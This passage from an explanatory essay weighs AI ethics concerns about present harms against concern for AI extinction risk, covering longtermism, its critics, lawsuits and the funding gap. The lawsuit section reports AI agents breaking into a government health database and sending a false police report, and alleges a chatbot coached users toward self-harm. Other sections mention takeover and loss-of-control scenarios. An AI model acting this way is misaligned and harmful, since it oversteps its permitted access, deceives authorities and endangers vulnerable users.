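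The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 drew attention to the same issue. Its charitable fund had committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, and MacAskill had advised the fund. Crary calls the fraud a sideshow. She would object just as strongly if every donor had earned the money legally, because private foundations spend tax-exempt wealth on public problems with little accountability to voters.

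In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a summary of their 2024 paper *AI and the Falling Sky*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues apply similar ideas to AI. They worry that talk of annihilation makes algorithmic bias, invasions of privacy and the loss of creative work look trivial. Alongside AI safety, they call for "AI justice", which means ensuring that everyone alive can lead at least a minimally good life, reducing global inequalities of wealth and power, and learning from feminist research on how AI oppresses people. They would begin by addressing the power of the largest AI companies and work with the communities that AI harms.

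The idea of a minimally good life gives a reason to help the worst-off first, even when helping others would do more good overall. Many criticisms of longtermism lack such a reason. But the idea does not show that preventing extinction can wait, because a catastrophe would also deprive the worst-off of a minimally good life. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, defends a basic rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Jecker and colleagues could accept this rule and still insist on helping those whom AI already harms, since taking a risk seriously does not require spending the whole budget on it.

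### Future people and women's bodies

Longtermists who want a very large future population usually reject the *intuition of neutrality*. According to this intuition, it matters how well people's lives go, but adding another happy person to the world is neither good nor bad in itself. Beckstead acknowledges that a related view, that nobody loses anything by never being born, would defeat his main argument.

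Women have a particular reason to care whether creating a happy life is as good as preventing a death, because they bear the children. If it is, a woman who decides against having a child passes up as much good as someone who declines to save a life. A government that believed this might treat her decision as public business. Governments have done so for other reasons. Romania banned most abortions in 1966 to raise its birth rate, and thousands of women died after illegal ones.

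MacAskill addresses the worry in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argues that having a child whose life goes well is good for the child and can benefit the world. But he also calls the decision deeply personal, says nobody should scold people who choose not to have children, and opposes restrictions on contraception and abortion.

His position is consistent, because a valuable act need not be a duty. Giving a kidney to a stranger may save a life, yet hardly anyone thinks the state may take one by force. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued similarly in her 1971 defence of abortion that even if a fetus has a right to life, it has no automatic right to use a woman's body. Longtermists also have little reason, by their own arithmetic, to press women to have children. One more birth adds one life and perhaps some descendants, while by Bostrom's estimate a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth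 100 million lives.

The objection has more force as a warning about how powerful people might use these ideas. Musk called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy", and he has said that low birth rates threaten civilisation more than global warming does. Someone who shares his fear but rejects MacAskill's limits could present pressure on women as a service to humanity. Such pressure can also come from outside longtermism. Émile Torres, a severe critic of longtermism, has called for lower birth rates, and governments have harmed women in pursuing that goal, as China did under its one-child policy. Women need a firm right to decide for themselves whether to have children, whatever the ideal size of the population.

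### TESCREAL and the history of eugenics

Gebru and Torres attack longtermism through its history. Torres is a philosopher who spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it. Their 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, names seven ideologies that they believe drive the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at least equal to a person's:

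- **Transhumanism** is the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves radically.
- **Extropianism** was the first organised transhumanist movement, which flourished in the early 1990s.
- **Singularitarianism** is the expectation that AI will improve itself until it far surpasses people.
- **Cosmism**, in its modern form, adds the ambition to colonise space and re-engineer the universe.
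- **Rationalism** here means a community, founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, that tries to reason and make decisions better.
- **Effective altruism** and **longtermism** complete the acronym.

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, published by Gebru's institute, DAIR, says that the values behind the pursuit of AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. Explaining the connection to Truthdig, Gebru and Torres said that the eugenicists of the early twentieth century wanted people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children and others to have fewer, and that some imagined replacing humanity with a superior species. Julian Huxley, a president of the British Eugenics Society, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957.

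Genetic engineering arrived in the 1970s, and by the 1980s enthusiasts were also discussing tiny machines that might rebuild the human body. They could now hope to improve people directly, without waiting generations for selective breeding. Torres calls this the second wave of eugenics and says modern transhumanism grew out of it. Its defenders call it "liberal" because individuals would choose their own enhancements, though Torres doubts the choice would stay free for long.

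Gebru links eugenics to AI through people such as Ben Goertzel, a cosmist who co-edited the first book on AGI in 2007. She says he wanted to build AGI to create beings that would succeed humanity. She had expected only a loose resemblance between eugenics and the movement to build AGI, and was surprised to find the connection so direct.

Bostrom is the clearest example of the overlap. He took part in the extropian movement and later helped found longtermism. In a 1996 email to an extropian mailing list, he said that Black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He published an apology in January 2023, repudiating the email but leaving it to others to decide whether genes contribute to differences in intelligence between groups. Crary considers the apology itself racist. Torres says that other leading longtermists have approvingly cited the work of Charles Murray,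 who is known for his claims about race and intelligence.

Brennan, writing in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, objects that the acronym joins groups with little in common. An effective altruist may buy bednets and fear advanced AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Gebru and Torres place both Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen in the bundle, although Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely and Andreessen thinks people who delay it will be responsible for deaths. Brennan also accuses Torres of treating strange thought experiments as if people meant to act on them. In one, Yudkowsky concluded that it would be better to torture one person for 50 years than to let an unimaginable number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye.

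Gebru and Torres can reply that people may share assumptions and still disagree. Brennan makes this reply for them, comparing TESCREAL to "liberal democracy", a label that covers both Republicans and Democrats. Globaia, an organisation that has published a guide to the paper, adds that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views in question, and that many people working on AI don't know about the connections. But the more loosely the label fits, the less we can infer from it about what any one person believes.

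The history also can't show whether the beliefs are true or the aims good. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to expose racial bias. Margaret Sanger, who campaigned for birth control in the United States, also supported eugenics, but few feminists conclude from this that women should give up contraception. The historical argument depends on whether the new idea keeps the objectionable part of the old one.

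Some longtermist reasoning does have a connection to eugenics. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom counts it as an existential disaster if people live on but permanently lose the chance to become "posthuman". He sees this as a disaster because he is a transhumanist. Beckstead, in comparing rich and poor countries, also ranks the rescue of different groups by how much they contribute, though his reasoning concerns economic conditions and not heredity. The fear that a machine with the wrong goals will kill everyone has no such connection, since a person who thinks humanity is perfect as it is could share it.

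The genealogy may explain why some people want to build AGI better than it explains why others fear it. If Gebru and Torres are right, companies are racing towards AGI partly because of a dream of replacing humanity, which would be a strong reason to stop them. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, and on that question is much closer to Yudkowsky than to Andreessen.

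### Which objections reach the argument from present lives

A person can reject almost everything distinctive about longtermism and still consider preventing extinction the top priority. For example, the essay *debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths* expresses conflicting feelings about whether creating a life is as good as saving one, but still treats extinction from AI as a very important risk, mostly because the risk seems so large.

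The reproductive objection therefore applies only to longtermism, since wanting to keep living people alive gives nobody a reason to create more people. The objection to aggregation also loses most of its force, as the last column of the table shows. When only present people count, a reduction in extinction risk has to be substantial before it outweighs a million lives. Shulman and Thornley still add up small chances of death across a whole population, but governments do the same when they decide whether to install crash barriers.

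The genealogical objection has little force against the argument from present lives, because that argument does not depend on a posthuman future. But the objection does give readers a reason to ask whether a particular advocate has such a future in mind, especially if that advocate is also building AGI.

Almost all of Crary's structural objection also applies to Shulman and Thornley's argument. They measure harm in deaths and dollars, so their calculation would give the same result whether the danger came from an AI company seeking profit or from an asteroid. If a company is exposing everyone to a risk of death without their consent, it is wronging them as well as endangering them. Crary's objection therefore affects who should pay to prevent extinction and whether the company should have a say in the rules, but it doesn't make preventing extinction less urgent.

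## The case against dividing the two concerns

Some researchers reject the choice between present harms and existential risk. In an early paper, *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, the Cambridge researchers Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that the division into two camps was a mistake and that each camp had a practical reason to read the other's work. People who fear distant dangers should care about today's policies and research, because these could affect what happens later. People who work on privacy or biased algorithms could learn from the other camp's experience of forecasting and planning for different futures.

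A law that lets inspectors see how a company tested its image generator would also help a government learn to inspect far more dangerous systems. Even when the two concerns are connected in this way, they can still compete for money.

### What "near-term" and "long-term" run together

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) questioned the labels "near-term" and "long-term". They found that writers used them for four separate things, each a matter of degree: how advanced the AI is, when its effects arrive, how well people understand the problem, and how large the harm could be. Most people would call sexualised deepfakes a near-term problem, and the table compares what that label suggests with the harm itself.

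| Dimension | What "near-term" suggests | Sexualised deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Today's systems | Today's systems make them, and better ones will make them more convincing |
| Impacts | Immediate | Distress comes at once, but copies can circulate for years |
| Certainty | Well understood | The injury to each woman is clear, but the effect on women's part in public life is not |
| Extremity | Any scale | Millions of images, but no direct threat to humanity's survival |

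The label "present harms" fits the technology much better than it fits the effects. Suppose that ten years of fabricated pornography persuaded many women not to stand for parliament. That would be a lasting and uncertain effect of a technology that already exists, and neither "present harms" nor "existential risk" covers it. Prunkl and Whittlestone warned that researchers neglect such cases, and asked whether injustices from current algorithms could make inequality permanently worse.

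"Long-term" is an equally poor label for an AI takeover, since some forecasters expect superintelligence by 2030. A takeover still differs from deepfakes because it is less certain and would be far worse, but neither difference is about timing.

The labels also lead people to argue against positions that nobody holds. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon, and concluded that experts did not consider it a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's argument for taking the threat seriously did not depend on superhuman AI being close.

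People can also share a priority for different reasons. One researcher might work on deepfakes because she thinks justice requires helping the worst-off first, and another because she thinks advanced AI is too far away to study usefully. If AI progress speeds up, as it has since 2020, the second researcher should reconsider, but the first need not.

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) points out that reserving the word "safety" for extinction risk implies that biased policing is not a safety issue for the people police arrest. Porcha Woodruff, for example, was eight months pregnant when Detroit police wrongly arrested her after a false facial recognition match.

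Clearer language does not end the dispute. Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect its main cause is a tension between working on the most extreme problems and working on the most certain ones, since the worst disasters are often those people understand least. They hope researchers can find problems in between, where the stakes are high but there is already enough evidence to make progress.

### How present harms could add up to a catastrophe

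In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how harms like deepfakes could lead to the collapse of civilisation. She observes that most writing on existential risk assumes a *decisive* catastrophe, an abrupt event such as a superintelligent machine taking control. Toby Ord even makes this part of the definition. Under her *accumulative* hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

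Her illustration is set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals can attack power and communication networks through insecure household devices. Surveillance discourages people from speaking freely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust their governments, and the governments are too busy with crises at home to help each other. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

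In a sudden takeover, a single system grows more powerful as it damages every important part of society. In the 2040 story, many ordinary systems each damage one part, and the damage spreads because the parts depend on each other. For example, banks need electricity, and a government in an emergency needs citizens who believe its announcements.

The slow damage matters because it could make a society less likely to recover from a disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10 per cent chance of such a blackout this century, and a 1 per cent chance that a healthy society would never recover from it. The risk of permanent collapse is then 0.10 × 0.01, or 1 in 1,000. If years of deception and surveillance raise the chance of never recovering to 5 per cent, the risk becomes 1 in 200, even though the blackout is no more likely. Strong institutions would help much less once a superintelligence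 had taken control, although they might help a government stop a company from building one.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread, but most economies recovered, so it does little to show that a collapse would be permanent. The 2040 story also includes engineered diseases and a simultaneous attack on three continents, which might cause a catastrophe even without deepfakes.

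She sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative route is less plausible than the decisive one, but she gives no probability for either. The accumulative route is a coherent possibility with little direct evidence so far, and she says researchers still need to test it with computer simulations.

If Kasirzadeh is right, people already harmed by AI know something about existential risk. She wants regulators in different sectors to share data and watch for signs that the damage is approaching a dangerous threshold, as financial regulators watch for trouble that could spread between banks. If officials discount a woman's report that a platform ignores complaints about fabricated pictures, they fail her and also lose an early warning.

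Standpoint theory would then apply to some existential risks as well as to present harms. For a sudden takeover, where people's experience of harm helps less, Kasirzadeh recommends central controls similar to those on nuclear weapons.

Defending concern about present harms in this way has a drawback. Meredith Whittaker objected to a society that takes a danger seriously only once it threatens the most privileged. If deepfakes matter because they might help bring down civilisation, then Daisy Dixon's injury matters only as part of that risk, and it would stop mattering if simulations showed that collapse was unlikely. Kasirzadeh does not make this mistake, but a funder who relied on her argument alone could. The argument works better as an extra reason to protect women than as the main one.

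### Joining the concerns in policy and in court

Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar route in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper published by AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making. In their account, human rights violations weaken democracies, which leaves governments unable to cooperate and leads to a failure to deal with existential threats. Müller and Spielkamp consider this about as plausible a path to collapse as misaligned AI, and think longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model.

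Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously and write that work on accountability and work on long-term safety could, in principle, inform each other. But they think real dialogue is impossible while longtermists multiply small probabilities by endless future generations, because the result outweighs every present concern.

That complaint does not apply to people who fear for those alive today. But Müller and Spielkamp also object to cost-benefit analysis that leaves no room for rights, and that objection does apply to Shulman and Thornley. A right not to be wrongly arrested means little if a large enough benefit to other people can always outweigh it.

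Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who became known for criticising exaggerated claims about current AI, have moved towards the middle ground that Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers were neglecting. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they announced that they would turn from AI's near-term effects to its "medium-term future".

A year later, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sorted opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the laws, habits and organisations that slow its effects, rather than by dates. They argue that many AI executives take only the technology seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who try to keep society safe mainly by slowing the models' progress. Others concentrate on protecting existing institutions from AI,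 and risk defending the status quo for its own sake.

Kapoor and colleagues want to reform institutions and treat alignment as one defence among many. They call resilience, roughly society's ability to withstand damage and recover, the most neglected defence. Society also loses this resilience in Kasirzadeh's story. Hospitals that could keep working during a cyberattack would be safer from criminals, hostile states and runaway AI agents, but little safer from a superintelligence that could overcome every defence. The plan therefore depends on AI's effects arriving slowly enough for people to adapt.

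On 12 November 2026, four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued over both concerns. They asked a judge in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). No American law directly forbids building a dangerously capable AI, so the groups relied on California's law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, such as computers.

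Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with harm already done, describing AI agents that got into an Australian government health database without permission and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. It then quotes leaders of AI companies on what could come next. Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent, and Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. Two days before the suit, Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

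Timnit Gebru dismisses such warnings as marketing, but the plaintiffs in the lawsuit treat them as admissions. If a company told the court that its chief executive had exaggerated, it would concede much of Gebru's point. But an executive's forecast is evidence only of what the executive believed or wanted people to believe, so the plaintiffs will need other evidence of how large the danger is.

State governments have joined the two concerns more closely. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want both financial penalties and an order barring the company from developing AI that improves itself unless it can ensure that the AI shares human values. Florida had sued over harm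 to children in June, and in September it asked the judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. If the lawsuit led to that pause, a case about harm to children has slowed advanced AI more than the 2023 pause letter did.

### Who would set the terms

Proposals for cooperation go back at least to Baum (2018), who hoped in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* that "presentists" and "futurists" could unite around their common interest in AI. *Bridging the gap* borrows the legal idea of an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For instance, someone who fears deepfakes and someone who fears an AI takeover could both back a law requiring companies to report serious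 incidents, without agreeing which danger is worse.

Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting between safety researchers and people who study fairness and accountability. "Sociotechnical" research examines an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) proposed topics the two groups could work on together, though researchers still write mostly with others in their own field.

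Some critics expect the better-funded side to absorb the other. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson noted that large companies were reportedly investing in AI safety while cutting the teams that worked on harm from current systems. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models. They thought the technical research that dominated AI safety could not answer the most important questions. Lazar later co-organised the Stanford workshop, so he evidently wanted to change the terms of cooperation rather than refuse it.

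AI safety has advantages besides money. *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes a community that sustains itself through its own web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions. According to Bristow and colleagues, people in AI ethics also see AI safety as better at recruiting students and placing sympathisers in influential jobs, although some people in AI safety dispute the imbalance.

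The joint research agenda gives the critics some support, because it proposes to "extend AI safety work" to social questions. A researcher who studies deepfakes would then join a field that others founded to prevent a different disaster. She might have to explain how her work reduces existential risk before anyone will fund it. The November lawsuit poses a similar risk, because its account of present harm opens with break-ins by AI agents, which resemble an AI takeover much more than sexualised images or wrongful arrests do.

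Keeping the two concerns apart would not bring AI ethics more money. A fairer arrangement would give people who work on present harms their own budget and an equal say in choosing joint projects. Incompletely theorised agreements also offer some protection, because each side can support a measure for its own reasons, but they work only for measures that both sides already want.

### When a budget forces a choice

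A regulator with money for 20 more staff could have them investigate complaints about fabricated pictures or test whether new AI agents stay under human control. Some powers, such as the right to demand a company's records, would help with both jobs, but staff time would still have to be divided between them. Kasirzadeh's own recommendation, that researchers give equal attention to sudden and accumulative catastrophes, also divides limited resources, and she offers no evidence that an equal split is right.

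Better information would settle only part of the disagreement. Bristow and colleagues think the deepest factual dispute is over how likely AI is to escape human control. They add that the two communities also differ in their values: one tries to protect as many people as possible, while the other gives priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. Because of this difference, two officials who agreed on every probability could still assign the 20 inspectors differently.

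But ranking dangers is different from ranking actions. A government that considers extinction the graver danger can still pass a law against sexualised deepfakes first, if the law is ready and would cost little. A government that puts present harms first might still pay a few people to test AI agents, if nobody else is doing it.

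## Whether attention to extinction takes attention from present harms

The distraction argument combines three claims that researchers can test separately: that warnings of extinction make the public care less about present harms, make the press cover those harms less, and draw money away from the people who work on them. Public concern may not be limited in the way a regulator's staff is. A regulator with 20 inspectors has to divide them between deepfakes and AI agents, but someone who starts to fear extinction can still worry about deepfakes.

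### What the argument assumes

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the distraction argument from newspapers, blogs and interviews and rebuilt it from two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI and investment in it increase.
- Technology executives dominate debates about AI policy while asking to regulate themselves.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
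- Politicians write laws for systems that do not exist yet.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that talk of existential risk causes the four effects. Investment in generative AI, for example, rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm. They also think executives are prominent because of the wealth and power they already had, as tobacco and energy executives were. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because tobacco companies played down the dangers of cigarettes, while the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement.

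The second premise is the weakest part of the argument. All four effects could occur without anyone neglecting present harms, unless the public agenda has room for only a fixed number of issues. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a very large danger can also draw people's attention to smaller ones from the same source, though they concede that some distraction could still happen.

A critic could repair the premise by limiting it to cases where time or space is fixed. For example, the *Moral Maze* panel's questions to Eleanor Drage about extinction took up minutes she wanted to spend discussing discrimination. But one broadcast can't show what happened across the many other programmes.

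Swoboda and colleagues base much of their reply on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald. He found that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms had held steady or grown since that spring's extinction warnings, and that AI ethics organisations were still winning grants. This was useful early evidence that interest had not collapsed, but researchers needed an experiment to show how much more interest there would have been without the warnings.

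### Public concern

Political scientists Hoes and Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part twice.

Of the four groups of participants, three read five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks and the third about benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

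Participants then judged up to three things about each existential risk, immediate risk and benefit: whether AI would cause it or be capable of causing it, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed these ratings. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With so many tests, some differences will look meaningful by chance, so the last column gives P values corrected for this. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

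| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change in rating | Corrected P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
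| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines raised people's estimates of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from present harms, the ratings for those harms would have fallen, but only one of the seven did. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, which just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

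The larger June experiment did not find this drop. But it was not an exact repeat, because half of the May participants were British and each May participant rated only one statement about present harms, while each June participant rated several. There could still be a small effect on how serious people think present harms are.

In June, participants generally thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They also rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. That would be strange if they were picturing the death of everyone on Earth, so many may have imagined something milder.

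The design has other limits. Participants answered after reading five headlines once, whereas the distraction argument is about years of coverage. By February 2024, even the group that read nothing had lived through a year of news about extinction. If that news had already dulled concern for present harms, it would have done so in every group, and the experiment could not have detected it. A rating scale also lets people give both dangers a nine, although a voter or an official may have to choose between them.

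In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. Arvind Narayanan went further when the study appeared, saying publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, partly because he saw the AI safety and AI ethics camps benefiting from each other's policy work even though they seldom cooperated.

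Later work has not settled whether the findings about individuals also apply to institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating chatbots as if they were people, accepts that the Zurich experiments are evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim. It considers the effects on funding, regulation and institutional agendas an open question, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI overlook documented harms.

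Extinction may also hold the public's attention poorly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling. Jobs did best and children also did well, while existential risk came last. Inequality, a central concern of AI ethics, did badly too, so participants did not simply prefer present harms.

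Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who work for organisations such as the Seismic Foundation and want to mobilise the public to demand regulation. They say that warnings of extinction moved them to act, so they had little reason to make extinction look unpersuasive, which makes the ranking more credible. But picking a message in a survey is much easier than writing to a politician, and they did not test whether a message about one subject weakened concern about another.

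They advise people who fear a catastrophe to talk about jobs and children, because this could build support for rules that also reduce the larger danger. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero after the pause letter and the extinction statement, and rose only in late August 2025, when the press reported suicides linked to chatbots. If they are right, extinction warnings depend on concern about present harms to reach the public agenda, which reverses the usual claim that the warnings distract from those harms. Campaigners who follow the advice should still be open about their aims, since a bereaved parent might object to learning that an organisation cared about her child's death mainly as a way to draw attention to something else.

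The evidence on public concern counts against the distraction argument. Reading about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe without reliably making them less worried about present harms. Nobody has yet run a comparable test over several years, or since the break-ins by AI agents in summer 2026.

### Press coverage

Newspapers could push present harms off the agenda even if no reader thought them less serious. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied English-language news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the pause letter and the extinction statement. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that described negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. The table shows the share of articles that mentioned each kind of risk. The shares total more than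 100 per cent because many articles mentioned several.

| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, political deception | 50.6 |
| Legal and rights-related | Invasion of privacy, discrimination | 32.9 |
| Cognitive | Damage to mental health, over-reliance on AI | 14.2 |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, sexual images made without consent | 8.3 |
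| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2 |
| Environmental | Use of energy and water | 1.9 |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 per cent of the articles, nearly twice the share for existential risk. Two of the concerns that feminist critics stress got much less coverage. The category that includes sexualised deepfakes appeared barely more often than extinction, and the environmental costs that Bender and Gebru had warned about in "Stochastic Parrots" hardly appeared at all. Extinction took up too little of the coverage to be the main reason these two concerns got so little. Jobs, elections and privacy took up far more.

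These figures are approximate. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, mostly because of paywalls, sign-up pages and missing content, so subscription newspapers may be under-represented. They also checked GPT-4o's sorting of a sample of 1,060 effects against their own and found that it had put about 15 per cent in a plainly wrong category. The half of the coverage classed as "societal" risks included predictions, such as future unemployment, as well as present harms.

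An average over almost three years can hide a short period in which extinction dominated the news. It also gives a front-page story the same weight as a paragraph on page 20, and doesn't show whom reporters quoted. Existential risk appeared in a larger share of articles from right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than from left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent).

Sweden is a useful place to check whether attention to extinction distracts from present harms, because the physicist Max Tegmark, who initiated the pause letter, is prominent in its AI debate. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, searched leading Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 opinion pieces that were really about AI. They classed 31 as mainly about short-term risks, such as biased face recognition, and 11 as mainly about long-term or hypothetical ones. The other 32 made no central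 argument about risk.

Warnings about short-term and long-term risks both became more common after the release of ChatGPT, but those about short-term risks increased more. Academics wrote the most pieces, 31 of the 74, while politicians wrote 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. No politician, non-governmental organisation or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk, but one mathematician wrote four pieces about it. In Sweden, at least, a few scholars brought extinction into public debate without much help from politicians or the technology industry.

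The sample is small, and the results depend on individual judgement because the researchers divided the articles among three readers. One of the researchers, Moa Johansson, had co-written an article in the sample whose title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems". She declared this, and a colleague classified the article. The count gives little support to the claim in that title, since articles about present problems outnumbered those about distant ones by almost three to one.

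The two studies show that extinction did not dominate coverage of AI's dangers over the period as a whole, though a critic could still be right about particular weeks, programmes or front pages. Neither study directly tests whether coverage of extinction displaced coverage of present harms. To test that, researchers would need to follow the same newspapers week by week and see whether stories about discrimination or deepfakes became rarer or moved to less prominent pages when extinction was in the news.

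### Money

The funding gap is much larger, and it favours AI safety. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it said in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion. That total counts some money twice, because some funders give through others, and it includes a little work on present harms, such as the OpenAI Foundation's work on AI's effects on young people.

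Comparable totals for AI ethics are harder to find, but one large commitment indicates the scale. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, promised $500 million over five years for a joint initiative, Humanity AI. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists its priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security. Gender is not on the list, though work on sexualised deepfakes might qualify under security. The commitment averages $100 million a year, while Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

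Individual grants differ even more. Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, received $500,000 in the first round of pooled grants, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, is 320 times as large. Feminist technology groups often work with far less. ICTworks reports that the Numun Fund, which supports such groups mainly in poorer countries, offers them $10,000 to $100,000 over two years.

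This gap doesn't show that one side took money from the other. Most of Coefficient Giving's funds come from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, while the foundations behind Humanity AI have their own endowments. Those foundations have also been giving more, so Grunewald's early finding that AI ethics could still raise money has held up. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, three months after the extinction statement. That November, ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest, and the $500 million promise followed two years later.

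Feminist groups have had a harder time getting funding, for reasons that seem to have little to do with AI safety. Numun Fund's *2025* (2025) describes "sudden droughts" in funding for both digital rights and gender justice. According to the Center for Global Development, the Netherlands used to supply more than half of the official aid for women's rights and gender equality organisations in the Global South, but has recently cut its contribution.

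Safiya Noble offered another explanation at a Stanford panel in May 2026. *Gender, Power and AI*, by the blogger flotisserie, reports her view that philanthropists are retreating from feminist research because it comes from the same tradition as criticism of philanthropy itself. Her explanation would apply even if nobody worried about extinction. *The Internet Was Supposed to Set Us Free*, from the Ford Foundation, describes one exception, the foundation's support for the Numun Fund.

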